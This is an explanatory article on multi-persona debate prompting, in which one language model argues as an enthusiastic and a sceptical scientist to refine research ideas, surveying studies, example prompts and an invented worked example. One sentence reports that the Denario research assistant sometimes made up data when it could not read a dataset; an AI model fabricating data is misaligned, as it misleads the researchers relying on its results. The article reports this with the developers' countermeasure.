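# Multi-persona debate prompting: one model as enthusiastic and sceptical scientist, and whether its ideas improve

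## What the technique is and where it came from

Multi-persona debate prompting is a way to improve an idea by having one language model argue for and against it. The model writes first as a scientist who champions the idea, then as a scientist who attacks it, and after one or more such exchanges it writes a revised version. The technique is meant for open-ended work that has no answer key, such as research hypotheses and experiment plans.

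### One model, two roles

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. The model produces each word from its context, which consists of the prompt, any standing instructions and the conversation so far. A persona is a part of the context that describes who the model should write as. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of debates among small models, uses fifty one-line personas that begin "You are", including an industrial safety inspector and a Roman imperial jurist.

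Suppose a chemist has an idea for a battery coating. The chemist gives the model the idea and asks it to argue for the idea as an enthusiastic colleague would. The chemist then asks for a sceptical colleague's reply, which the model writes with the enthusiast's argument in its context. The enthusiast is the proposer, who also defends and revises the idea, and the sceptic is the critic. One turn by each makes a round. At the end, a moderator, which may be a third role or just a last request, turns the exchange into a single revised idea.

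Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should we be going MAD?* that debates of this kind work entirely through the context, with no update to the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training). The sceptic therefore has no knowledge that the enthusiast lacked. The two differ only in their instructions and in the text already written when each responds, so anything the exchange adds has to come from those differences. An instruction to look for faults makes different sentences likely, and an objection, once written, influences everything that follows it.

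Two neighbouring methods are easy to confuse with this one. In self-critique, a model criticises and revises its own answer without taking on opposed personas. In multi-agent debate, separate instances of a model, or of different models, exchange arguments. The border with multi-agent debate is thin. An "instance" of the same model is just another call to it, and if every instance sees the whole transcript, the difference is mostly bookkeeping. It becomes real when the instances run on different models or keep private contexts. Published labels are no guide here, since the same method can appear as "multi-agent debate" in one paper and "Multi-Persona" in the next. (Debate is also the name of a proposal for supervising AI systems, which has a different purpose.)

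### Three methods from 2023

The ingredients of the technique came together in 2023. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, supplied the loop. One model writes a draft, the same model writes feedback on it, and the same model revises. If x is the task, y₀ the first draft and f₀ the feedback on that draft, then each new draft is

yₜ₊₁ = M(p ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ f₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fₜ)

where M is the model, p is the instruction to revise, and ‖ means that one text follows another. All the formula records is that every earlier draft and every earlier criticism stays in the context. Debate prompting keeps this structure and changes the instructions.

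Across seven tasks, Self-Refine beat a single pass (one answer, with no critique or revision) by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gain varied widely by task. With GPT-4, refined dialogue replies were preferred 74.6% of the time, against 25.4% for unrefined ones, while the share of mathematics problems solved rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem in mathematics was the feedback, since ChatGPT's comment on its own work was "everything looks good" 94% of the time.

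Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, put several personas inside one model. Under their Solo Performance Prompting, the model names participants useful for the task and writes what each would contribute. A leader persona then drafts an answer, collects comments and revises, all in a single output. A participant can be an expert or a member of the intended audience, such as a ten-year-old child. When GPT-4 had to write a story that included the answers to ten trivia questions, it got 84.7% of the answers right with this method and 77.0% without. On logic puzzles the figures were 68.3% and 57.7%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed no comparable benefit.

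These personas cooperate, and none is assigned to object. Wang and colleagues scored the stories by counting trivia answers because, in their early trials, even people found it very hard to say which story was better overall. Comparing two research ideas poses the same problem, and there are no trivia answers to count.

The technique's use of opposition came from Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They argued that self-reflection, in which a model critiques its own answer over several iterations, suffers from "degeneration of thought", meaning that once a model has settled confidently on an answer, further reflection produces no new thinking, even if the answer is wrong. They suggested that biases from training, resistance to change and a lack of outside feedback cause this. To demonstrate the effect, they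 made models complete five iterations of either reflection or debate and marked by hand whether each iteration disagreed with the one before. The models using reflection seldom disagreed with themselves.

In Liang and colleagues' remedy, an affirmative debater answers the question, a negative debater is told to disagree and give its own answer, and a judge decides when to stop and which answer to take. The same model plays all three roles in the main tests. They tried it on 200 arithmetic questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a circle rolls once around another circle of three times its radius, and the question is how many turns it makes. The correct answer is four, but three is tempting. GPT-3.5 alone got 26.0% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with a majority vote over several independent answers, and 37.0% with debate.

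This is the nearest thing to early support for the technique, but there are two reasons not to treat it as vindication. First, the negative debater was instructed to disagree, so much of the extra disagreement in the debates is by design, and only the accuracy figures count as evidence of better thinking. Second, the questions are ones on which first answers tend to be wrong. If three first answers in four are wrong, objecting to the first answer is a good policy even when the objection is poor. Smit and colleagues later varied how much the second debater should agree with the first, and found that the effect did depend on the type of question. Disagreement helped on the counter-intuitive arithmetic, while agreement helped on medical exam questions.

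Later papers have varied the technique. In *Town Hall Debate Prompting*, Sandwar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had one model write a three-round debate among several personas, who then voted. With five personas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37.0% of a set of logic-grid puzzles, compared with 28.9% with ordinary step-by-step prompting, but the smaller GPT-4o mini's score fell from 18.5% to 14%. *MAR* (2025) includes a critic called the Skeptic, meant to counter confirmation bias.

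More recent work applies the pattern to science. *Multi-Persona Debate System for Automated Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it to generate hypotheses. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), several experts, a critic and a moderator produce one research proposal, which lists unanswered objections as limitations. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) comes closer to the one-model arrangement, because a single model plans a debate about a proposal, writes the whole conversation and continues working with that text in its context.

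### The two hopes behind it

One hope is that a model told to act as a sceptic will produce objections that it would leave out of an ordinary review of its own draft, which may be bland. The other hope is that answering these objections will improve the idea and not just make it longer.

Madaan and colleagues attribute the "everything looks good" result to the model's inability to detect errors in reasoning that looked consistent. The result could otherwise seem to favour the first hope, since it looks like excessive politeness about the model's own work. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose to more than 5%. A sceptical persona cannot replace such a source, because it will object to right and wrong answers alike. The role can therefore help only with faults that the model can detect but does not mention by default. It seems plausible that research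 ideas have many of these faults (a missing control group, for example), but the mathematics results cannot settle it.

The best early evidence for the second hope is Madaan and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of feedback. When rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. When making code faster, its scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively. So what the critic writes matters, but how much varies widely by task.

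Revision can also make answers worse. Wang and colleagues ran Self-Refine on a word-guessing game and saw the score fall from 75.2% to 64.6% after one iteration, because the model tended to change answers that were already good. In a debate, the proposer may also give up a position to reach agreement when no argument justifies it, which is called sycophantic concession.

### What counts as a better idea

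Whether an idea has improved depends on what one wants from it. Four qualities come up again and again:

- **Novelty:** how far the idea departs from what people have already done.
- **Feasibility:** whether somebody could carry it out with the methods, time and money available.
- **Likely truth:** whether the hypothesis is probably correct or, for a proposed method, whether it would probably work.
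- **Importance:** how much would follow if the idea turned out to be right.

Studies use slightly different criteria to judge research ideas. Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked expert reviewers to score novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness from 1 to 10, and to give an overall score. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026) adds groundedness, or whether each core claim traces back to a particular paper or result. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), the judge who scores validity, feasibility, significance and clarity is told to ignore novelty, which is assessed separately.

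*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) treats a good idea as one that has both novelty and value. The two are hard to achieve together, which is a good reason to keep their scores separate. A new idea has less evidence behind it than a familiar one, which comes with a track record and working tools, and the reason nobody had tried it may become clear only in the laboratory. *IdeaScientist* (2026) cites several expert studies suggesting that greater novelty may reduce feasibility once someone carries out the idea.

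An idea's likely truth and its importance conflict for a more basic reason. The claim that a compound slows ageing in all mammals would matter much more than the claim that it does so in mice, but it cannot be more probable, because it includes the claim about mice. A critic who keeps asking for qualifications will therefore push an idea towards being true but unimportant, and a single overall score could still rise. Even in Self-Refine's low-stakes acronym-writing task, some revisions improved one aspect of the output and made another worse.

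### Five features for comparing studies

Most published evidence concerns close relatives of the technique. No controlled study appears to have tested the exact arrangement, with one model, an enthusiast and a sceptic, research ideas as the output, human experts as judges, and equal computing effort for the alternatives. How much a given result says about the technique depends on five features:

1. **One model or several.** Different models bring different knowledge and different mistakes, so a gain from mixing them may not carry over to one model in two roles.
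2. **Opposed attitudes or not.** A panel of helpful specialists is a test of personas. It is not a test of having someone argue against the idea.
3. **Ideas or questions with known answers.** A debate that finds the right answer to a puzzle has shown something useful, but a research idea has no single right answer to find.
4. **Human or model judges.** A model judge is a language model that scores or ranks outputs. *IdeaScientist* lists the known weaknesses: such judges can disagree with one another, prefer their own output and reward style. Human panels are slower and usually small. For *Many Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), ten computer science PhD students rated abstracts without knowing which method lay behind each.
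5. **Matched compute or not.** Compute is matched when each method may use the same number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) or the same amount of money. Several rounds of debate cost far more than a single pass, and the same budget could have bought several independent attempts.

The early methods compare with the target as follows.

| Method | Models | Opposed attitudes | Task | Judged by | Matched compute in the main comparison |
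|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues) | One | No | Writing, code, mathematics | People, GPT-4 and automatic measures | No |
| Solo Performance Prompting (Wang and colleagues) | One | No, the personas cooperate | Trivia stories, word game, logic puzzles | Known answers | No |
| Affirmative against negative (Liang and colleagues) | One in the main tests | Yes | Arithmetic, translation | Known answers; people and automatic measures for translation | No |
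| Town Hall (Sandwar and colleagues) | One | Personas rebut each other, with no fixed sides | Logic puzzles | Known answers | No |
| Multi-persona debate prompting | One | Yes | Research ideas | Human experts, ideally | Yes, ideally |

Another reason to be cautious about the 2023 results is that they come from older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and weaker ones of that time). Shahhosseini and colleagues cite work in which the advantage of multi-agent systems shrinks as the underlying models improve, and a strong model on its own often does just as well.

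## Writing the two roles and running the exchange

Anyone with access to a language model can run the technique by hand, since it needs only a problem statement and a prompt for each role. The steps are:

1. State the problem and the constraints on a solution.
2. Supply the relevant literature.
3. Have the proposer write a first idea.
4. Have the critic raise numbered objections and give, for each, the observation that would settle it.
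5. Have the proposer answer every objection, either by revising the idea or by rebutting the objection.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for as many rounds as planned.
7. Have a moderator write the final idea and list the objections that remain unresolved.

*The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes a research assistant that runs a similar loop. An agent (a language model with its own instructions and task) called idea_maker proposes a project, and another called idea_hater criticises it. In the fast version, they alternate for three iterations and then idea_maker has a last turn, which takes about 15 seconds in total with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A slower version starts with five ideas, cuts them to two after one critique and to one after the next, and takes about four minutes and costs about a dollar. By default, the slower version uses a different company's model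 for each role, so it is not strictly a one-model debate. Starting with several ideas still seems sensible, because some ideas can't be fixed, and objections can help to choose between ideas as well as improve them.

The problem statement deserves more effort than it usually gets. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues found that Denario's behaviour depended critically on it, and they advise describing any data down to the columns and units. They also include constraints such as the available computing power. They usually add an instruction not to make up data, because Denario sometimes did so when it could not read a dataset.

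Access to the literature matters most for judging novelty. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, tested this on Google's hypothesis-generating system by giving its reviewing agent ideas from papers published after the model's training data ended. Because the ideas were already in print, a good reviewer should have scored them low for novelty. The agent gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. Search made the test easy because the agent could find the paper each idea came from, but the result does show that a critic's opinion on novelty is worth little without access to the literature.

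Step 4 requests an observation to make objections specific. An objection like "This may not generalise" applies to nearly every idea, and no reply can settle it. To name a result that would settle an objection, the critic must first work out what the objection predicts. *IdeaScientist* similarly requires proposals to include falsifiable predictions and the conditions that would refute them.

The first idea is also worth saving. When Co-Scientist improves a hypothesis, it adds the new version to the pool and leaves the old one in place, so a flawed improvement cannot replace a good original. Someone running a debate by hand can easily do the same.

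### Prompts for the three roles

These prompts are untested starting points. The enthusiast's opening prompt could be:

> You are a scientist who believes this problem can be solved. Propose one idea, using the problem statement, constraints and papers provided. State its central claim in one sentence. Explain why it should work and how it differs from the closest earlier work. Describe an affordable experiment that could prove it wrong.

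Stating the claim in one sentence makes it easy to see later whether the debate has weakened it. The comparison with earlier work makes it harder to present an old idea as new, and the experiment gives the sceptic something definite to attack. For later turns, the enthusiast needs different instructions:

> Answer every objection by number. Write REVISE and give the changed text, or write REBUT and give the reason or evidence that the objection does not account for. Do not give up a point just to reach agreement, and do not weaken the central claim unless an objection requires it. Then write out the whole idea again.

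The two labels make it obvious when the enthusiast has skipped an objection. The warning about agreement is meant to prevent sycophantic concessions, though an instruction alone may not be enough. Writing out the whole idea gives the next critic a complete text to read.

The sceptic's prompt could be:

> You are a scientist who doubts that this idea will work. Raise up to four objections, the most damaging first, and continue the numbering from any earlier round. For each, quote the passage you object to, explain what would go wrong, name an observation that would settle the matter, and say which result would prove you wrong. Do not praise the idea or comment on its style. If you have no serious objection, write "none".

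Quoting a passage ties each objection to something in the idea. The limit and the option to write "none" both discourage padding. Without that option, the sceptic would object to good and bad ideas alike.

The ban on praise keeps the roles apart. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, separate the roles more strictly to score school essays. Their Advocate may discuss only an essay's strengths and their Skeptic only its weaknesses, and another agent reads both and gives the score. This suits scoring because neither debater has to change anything. It would be a mistake to give the Advocate's instructions to an enthusiast who has to revise an idea, because the enthusiast must be allowed to admit that something is wrong with it.

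Finally, the moderator:

> You took no part in this debate. Write the final idea for someone who has not read it, using only changes that the debate supports. Then list every objection by number as resolved, rebutted or open, and give your reason. Treat an objection as open if nobody answered it or if only new evidence could answer it. For each open objection, repeat the observation that would settle it.

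The moderator should be restricted to changes from the debate because no critic will see what it adds. The list keeps objections from being lost between rounds. It also separates rebuttals that answer the objection from those that only sound good, which the enthusiast is badly placed to do.

### Three ways to run the exchange

The same prompts can go into one call to the model or into several. The choice determines what each side can see.

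| Arrangement | What the enthusiast sees | What the sceptic sees | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call writes the whole dialogue | Both roles' instructions and all the text so far | The same | Cheap and quick, but the two sides are barely independent |
| Alternating calls with a shared transcript | Its own instructions and the transcript | Its own instructions and the transcript | The sceptic can follow up on replies, but the replies can also sway it |
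| Separate contexts | Its own instructions, the idea and the objections | Its own instructions, the problem, the literature and the current idea | The sceptic judges only what is on the page, but may repeat old objections |

If a single call generates the whole debate, the model writes the enthusiast's proposal with the sceptic's instructions already in its context. It might leave an obvious gap for the sceptic to find and the enthusiast to fill, producing a neat dialogue but only a small improvement in the idea. This is conjecture, but alternating calls would prevent it if each call included only the instructions for its own role. They also let the user step in between turns, for example to correct a false statement before the other side builds on it.

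The case for separate contexts is that a critic who has read the defence of an idea may go easy on it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested a version of this claim. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The scores are F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that were real:

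| What the reviewer saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished piece, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The whole session that produced the piece | 27.1% |
| The original request and the piece, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The whole session and a first review, for a second review | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old session, but it did not clearly beat a single review in the old session or a fresh session that included the request. An earlier version of the paper reported advantages over both, but they disappeared when Song analysed all the runs and excluded one whose records could not be verified. Reviews in every condition missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

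This suggests that separate contexts matter more in later rounds of a debate than in the first. A sceptic who returns to a shared transcript is in roughly the same position as Song's second reviewer, although in a debate the idea has changed in the meantime. The evidence is limited because Song's reviewers had no sceptical persona and were looking for planted mistakes, not weaknesses in a research idea. The sceptic still needs to see the constraints to judge feasibility.

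Starting a model in a fresh context does not give it new knowledge. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the findings of two reviews overlapped by 52.2% when the same model wrote both and by 37–46% when different models did.

Seeing each other's text also seems to make debaters more alike. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three small models discuss how world events might affect inflation, and varied what each could see. Their answers shared the fewest words when no model could see the others' answers. Shared vocabulary is a crude measure, because people reuse words when they respond to one another's points. Still, the result is a reason to generate several first ideas in separate contexts before the debate begins.

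A reasonable default is to use separate contexts and give the sceptic a short list of earlier objections and their status. This avoids most repetition without making the sceptic read the enthusiast's full arguments.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has a language model that answers short factual questions, each with one correct answer, and wants to know which answers a person should check. The researcher cannot inspect the model's internals but can make up to ten extra calls per question.

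The enthusiast proposes having the model reword each question five ways and answer every version. If any new answer differs from the original, the method flags the original as a likely error. The central claim is that answers that change when the question is reworded are more likely to be wrong. The test uses 1,000 questions with known answers, and the claim fails if flagged answers are wrong no more often than the rest.

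In the first round, the sceptic raises four objections:

1. A model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it however the question is worded, so the method will miss the error. The share of wrong answers that stay the same across all the wordings would settle this.
2. Rewording can change the question. "When did the war end?" and "When did the fighting stop?" may have different answers. Two people could settle this by checking whether 200 pairs of questions ask the same thing.
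3. The method would treat "New York" and "New York City" as a disagreement. A hand count of such cases among 100 flagged answers would settle this.
4. A model's answers vary anyway, because it picks words partly at random. Repeating the original question might work just as well. A comparison of the two methods at equal cost would settle this.

The enthusiast revises the idea in response to the first three objections. The claim now covers only unstable errors, and the study will report how many errors the method misses. One extra call will check that each rewording keeps the meaning of the question, and another will decide whether the answers mean the same thing. This brings the total to eight extra calls, which is within the limit. The enthusiast rebuts objection 4, arguing that repeating the question varies only the random choice of words, while rewording it also exposes answers that depend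 on a particular phrase.

The sceptic reads the revised idea and raises two more objections:

5. The model that answers the questions also makes both checks, so it may make the same mistake in each. If it confuses two scientists with the same surname, it may accept a rewording that swaps one for the other. A comparison with human judgements, made separately for questions that the model gets right and wrong, would settle this.
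6. Some questions have several correct answers, such as "Name a river in France", and the method would flag correct answers to them. The share of flagged answers to such questions that are correct would settle this.

The enthusiast accepts objection 5 and adds a human check of 200 cases. It rebuts objection 6 because the problem statement already excludes questions with several answers.

The moderator's final idea is to flag an answer if its meaning changes when the question is reworded, to catch only unstable errors. The study will compare this method with simply repeating the question, using equal compute, and people will check a sample of the model's judgements about meaning. The moderator lists objections 1, 2 and 3 as resolved, but notes that the solutions to 2 and 3 depend on the answer to 5. It lists objection 6 as rebutted and objections 4 and 5 as open.

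Objection 4 is the most important of the six, because there would be little reason to reword anything if repetition worked as well. The enthusiast's rebuttal was plausible, but only an experiment can show whether it is right, so the moderator was correct to leave the objection open. Objection 6 resulted from overlooking a constraint and contributed nothing. The response to objection 1 made the claim more likely to be true but less important, because the claim no longer covers errors that a model makes consistently.

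### Simulated debate in Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist uses simulated debate both to generate hypotheses and to rank them. In the generation prompt published by Gottweis and colleagues, the model plays an expert in a collaborative discussion. The prompt contains the research goal, the criteria for a good hypothesis, an overview of earlier reviews and the transcript so far. The model proposes three distinct hypotheses in the first turn. In each later turn it asks about anything unclear, critiques the hypotheses' usefulness and level of detail, suggests improvements and ends with a refined version. The discussion usually lasts three to five turns, with a maximum of ten, and then the model writes "HYPOTHESIS" followed by a self-contained account of the idea.

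Co-Scientist gives every turn the same instructions, which combine criticism with improvement and call for a "helpful and collaborative approach", so there is no separate enthusiast or sceptic. The final account doesn't have to list unresolved objections, so it can leave out a weakness that the experts discussed but never fixed. A separate reviewing agent later makes up for some of this by breaking the hypothesis into its assumptions and checking each one without the surrounding context.

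To rank hypotheses, a single model call simulates a panel of experts who compare two hypotheses and choose one. Gottweis and colleagues compared this debate prompt with a plain request to pick the better hypothesis, using pairs in which one hypothesis was correct. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two prompts were about equally accurate on random pairs, but the debate prompt was more accurate when both hypotheses had high ratings. The debate prompt also almost eliminated the model's tendency to favour whichever hypothesis came second. This is good evidence that a simulated debate can help a model choose between finished ideas, but the comparison didn't test whether debate improves them.

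Co-Scientist's laboratory results do not show how much the debate contributed. Experts picked three of its new drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, for example, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited several leukaemia cell lines. That is an impressive result for the whole system, but literature search, repeated ranking and the experts' own selection all helped to produce it.

### Unresolved objections in *Distill, Debate, Discover*

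*Distill, Debate, Discover* (October 2026) focuses more on what happens to objections. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, plays three experts, a moderator and a critic. Each expert starts with a summary of a different line of research. The experts agree on a problem, propose approaches and revise a shared draft over three rounds.

The critic reads only the current draft and the latest summary of the discussion. It may raise up to six issues, or none, each with a quoted passage and a suggested correction. It is friendlier than the sceptic because it is told to read as "someone who wants this paper to exist". It isn't meant to judge novelty or importance, which may protect bold ideas from a reviewer who prefers safe ones.

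After each round of revision, the moderator updates the draft and records which points the experts have settled, what they have dropped and why, and which objections nobody has answered. Each objection stays on the record until someone answers it. In the final proposal, the moderator has to fix any remaining issue if the discussion offers a way to do so, and otherwise state it as a limitation. The prescribed format has no field for limitations, so they have to go under a heading such as method or experiment, where they are easier to overlook than in a separate list.

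One of the published debates concerns how far a chatbot should let its memories of a user influence its replies. The first draft gave each memory an "influence budget" but described it only through examples. The critic objected that the budget might be a mere label and that random variation could explain any effect. In response, the experts made the idea more precise by defining four levels of influence, from excluding a memory to letting it change a plan. The critic also pointed out that the planned study could not test a rule under which uncertain memories lose influence with repeated use. The experts narrowed the proposal by removing this rule from the main study, and the final version mentions it only as future work.

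Two model judges compared the system's proposals with those of three other idea generators on 100 topics in language processing. On average, both judges rated its proposals highest, though AI Scientist-v2 came first for feasibility. Two human researchers who ranked proposals on ten of the topics also put the system first overall.

The closest thing to a test of the debate itself compared the full system with a single agent that received all three research summaries, then drafted, reviewed and revised a proposal in one response. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the two systems' proposals on 30 topics. Counting ties as half a win, the single agent won 19.2% of the comparisons on novelty, 11.7% on expected effectiveness and 51.7% on feasibility. The gaps in novelty and expected effectiveness are large, but the single agent also lacked the separate experts, the independent critic and the extra rounds,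 and it used far less computing, so any of these differences could explain them. No human judges checked the results.

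## Choosing personas, rounds and temperature

The steps above don't specify the two scientists' personas, the number of rounds or the temperature (how random the model's output is). *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on personas and rounds. In its experiments, a single small model, GPT-4o-mini, proposed, criticised and revised research ideas, and the researchers changed one feature of this loop at a time.

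### More critics, more rounds or a specialist

Ueda and colleagues used seven topics in language-model research, including bias, coding and factuality. They ran each of ten configurations 20 times per topic and got five ideas from each run, which makes 7,000 ideas.

Their first measure, the non-duplicate ratio, tracks the variety of ideas. It is the share left after software removes ideas that are too similar to others. The software compares ideas by converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

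The second measure, Precision@N, concerns quality. GPT-4 compared pairs of proposals, one from ordinary self-critique and one from the configuration under test, and picked the better one. Repeated comparisons gave every proposal a score. Precision@N is the share of the N top-scoring proposals that came from the tested configuration, so 0.5 means the configuration did as well as self-critique.

| Configuration | Non-duplicate ratio | Precision@10 | Precision@20 | Precision@40 |
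|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.69 | – | – | – |
| Self-critique, one round | 0.77 | – | – | – |
| Two critics in parallel | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Three critics in parallel | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Four critics in parallel | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Two rounds | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Three rounds | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Four rounds | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
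| Specialist critic | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Specialist proposer | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Critique mainly improves variety. Out of every 100 ideas, 69 passed the filter without critique, 77 with one round and 85 with three. A fourth round added only one more.

Judged quality barely changed. The highest share in the table is 0.55, for the specialist critic. The top tens for the seven topics have 70 places in total, so 0.55 means 38 or 39 places, compared with 35 at parity. If the places were independent, chance would typically shift the share by about 0.06, which is more than the 0.05 advantage. The specialist critic is the only configuration above 0.5 at all three cut-offs, which is a mild reason to prefer it.

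The dashes in the first row matter more than the numbers below them, because the paper does not compare quality with and without critique. Its tables therefore cannot show that any of these loops beats a single pass. The judge was a single model, with no human ratings to check it against. Ueda and colleagues recommend three critics with two or three rounds, but none of the ten configurations combined several critics with several rounds.

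Some of the extra variety may be superficial. The critic mostly asks for missing datasets, metrics and example prompts, and once two versions of the same idea have different details, the software may no longer flag them as duplicates. The revision prompt also lets the model replace a fundamentally flawed idea with a new one, which would produce real variety.

That critic is also not really a sceptic. Its prompt tells it to give "constructive feedback" and identify anything a student could not finish within two months, but not to consider whether the central claim is false.

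### How many rounds to run

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, concludes from Ueda and colleagues' work that three rounds are often sufficient. That is fair as a statement about variety, but variety only helps someone who wants a pool of ideas to choose from, not a chemist refining one battery coating.

For a single idea, the closest evidence comes from systems that revise whole papers. *HLER* (2026) describes one that writes economics papers and has a model review each draft. Over 12 runs, the mean score rose from 4.8 out of 10 to 5.9 after one revision, and final drafts, usually reached after two or three revisions, averaged 6.3. Clarity rose by 2.1 points and novelty by 0.3. *AppliedScientist* (2026) applied repeated AI review to 30 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. The revisions fixed most of the empirical weaknesses but only 2 of the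 18 that concerned the idea itself. These results suggest that later rounds mostly polish the work, though they probably understate what a debate could do, because the central idea of a finished paper is harder to change than a one-page idea.

Longer discussions may also trade one quality for another. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Brainstorming*, had three agents discuss a topic and then write a proposal, with a model as judge. When they extended the exchange from five rounds to eight and then twelve, the overall score went from 7.96 to 8.09 to 8.11. Novelty rose from 7.90 to 8.27, while workability slipped from 7.70 to 7.59. (All three agents speak in each of their rounds except the last, which is for writing up.)

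Some evidence favours running more rounds. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026), variety peaked at the second iteration and novelty gained little at the third, but the share of high-quality ideas kept rising. That system got its best results on quality with teams of five to seven agents, so its later iterations may add more than a sceptic's third turn would.

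The amount of rewriting is a poor sign of whether another round was worthwhile. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) reports a test whose main comparisons the researcher fixed in advance. A model proposed ideas for 150 research contexts and revised each one twice, either with feedback or after a neutral request to revise. Feedback moved the ideas further from their starting points than the neutral request did, but brought them no closer to the research that followed. This isn't a test of quality, since a good idea may be one that nobody followed up.

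### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. The model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here τ is the temperature. When τ is close to 0, the model nearly always picks the top-scoring token, so repeated runs give almost the same output. A higher τ makes the model more likely to pick unlikely tokens.

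The fullest study of temperature in a debate-like loop is by Abdali, Solodko and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflecting Large Language Models*. Their method borrows from the philosopher Hegel, and a single model does all the writing:

1. The loop starts from a short claim, the thesis.
2. The model imagines a person with an opposed or unrelated perspective and writes that person's case, the antithesis.
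3. The model writes a synthesis, which qualifies or drops the statements that conflict. A summary of it becomes the next thesis.

This setup is close to a proposer and a critic, except that nobody defends the thesis. The synthesis has to reconcile the two views, so the model cannot rebut a bad objection and keep the thesis unchanged.

Abdali and colleagues kept the antithesis at a temperature of 0.5. Lower values produced objections that addressed the thesis directly, and higher values produced ones that wandered away from it. For the synthesis they compared a fixed temperature with one that falls at each iteration i:

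τ(i) = τ₀ · exp(−θi)

The starting temperature τ₀ was 0.7, and θ sets how fast the temperature falls (θ = 0 keeps it fixed). Among the falling schedules, θ = 0.3 gave the highest novelty scores. Its temperatures over five iterations are roughly 0.70, 0.52, 0.38, 0.28 and 0.21. The fall is meant to let the model explore ideas in early syntheses and refine them in later ones.

The novelty scores come from a panel of three models, which voted on whether each synthesis followed the instructions and whether it added anything to the previous thesis. The loop stopped when either vote failed, and the score is the share of the permitted iterations that passed. A high score therefore means that the loop kept adding material. Abdali and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure whether the idea is new to the field.

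In one physics example, the panel voted the result novel even though it stayed close to textbook physics. The thesis was that energy is continuous. The first synthesis was the textbook view that energy is continuous in classical settings and quantised in quantum ones. Four more iterations added that quantum field theory can bridge the two descriptions and that its limits at intermediate scales need critical evaluation.

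Neither schedule did better overall on questions with known answers. Abdali and colleagues tested five models on four benchmarks. Of the 20 comparisons, each schedule won nine and two were ties, and the gap never exceeded 1.3 percentage points. For idea generation, they ran no significance tests and advise tuning the settings for each topic. Their more useful observation may be that the most novel syntheses came early, while later oppositions were sometimes repetitive.

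Outside debates, raising the temperature makes output slightly more varied. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o for product ideas aimed at students. The ideas' diversity score rose from 0.618 at temperature 0 to 0.679 at temperature 1, compared with 0.773 for ideas from people. Above 1, the output often became nonsensical. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) found a similar limit with a small Llama model. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.0 increased diversity without producing more invalid molecules, but validity fell at 1.25 and 1.5.

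Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that a temperature of 1.5 barely helped and that 2.0 produced garbled text. The newer reasoning model they also tested has no temperature setting, so some users can't make this choice.

### Personas that add expertise

A persona can name a field ("You are an organic chemist") or an attitude ("You doubt that this will work"). Nearly all the research is on personas that name a field.

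Deng and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that such personas increase variety. They ran 99 sessions with GPT-4o, asked for ten fitness products in each, and sorted the ideas by industry context, need met and product form. Without personas, the sessions covered 89 combinations of the three. With personas of 99 well-known fitness entrepreneurs they covered 164, and with personas of 99 ordinary people picked at random they covered 208, as many as 99 human participants did.

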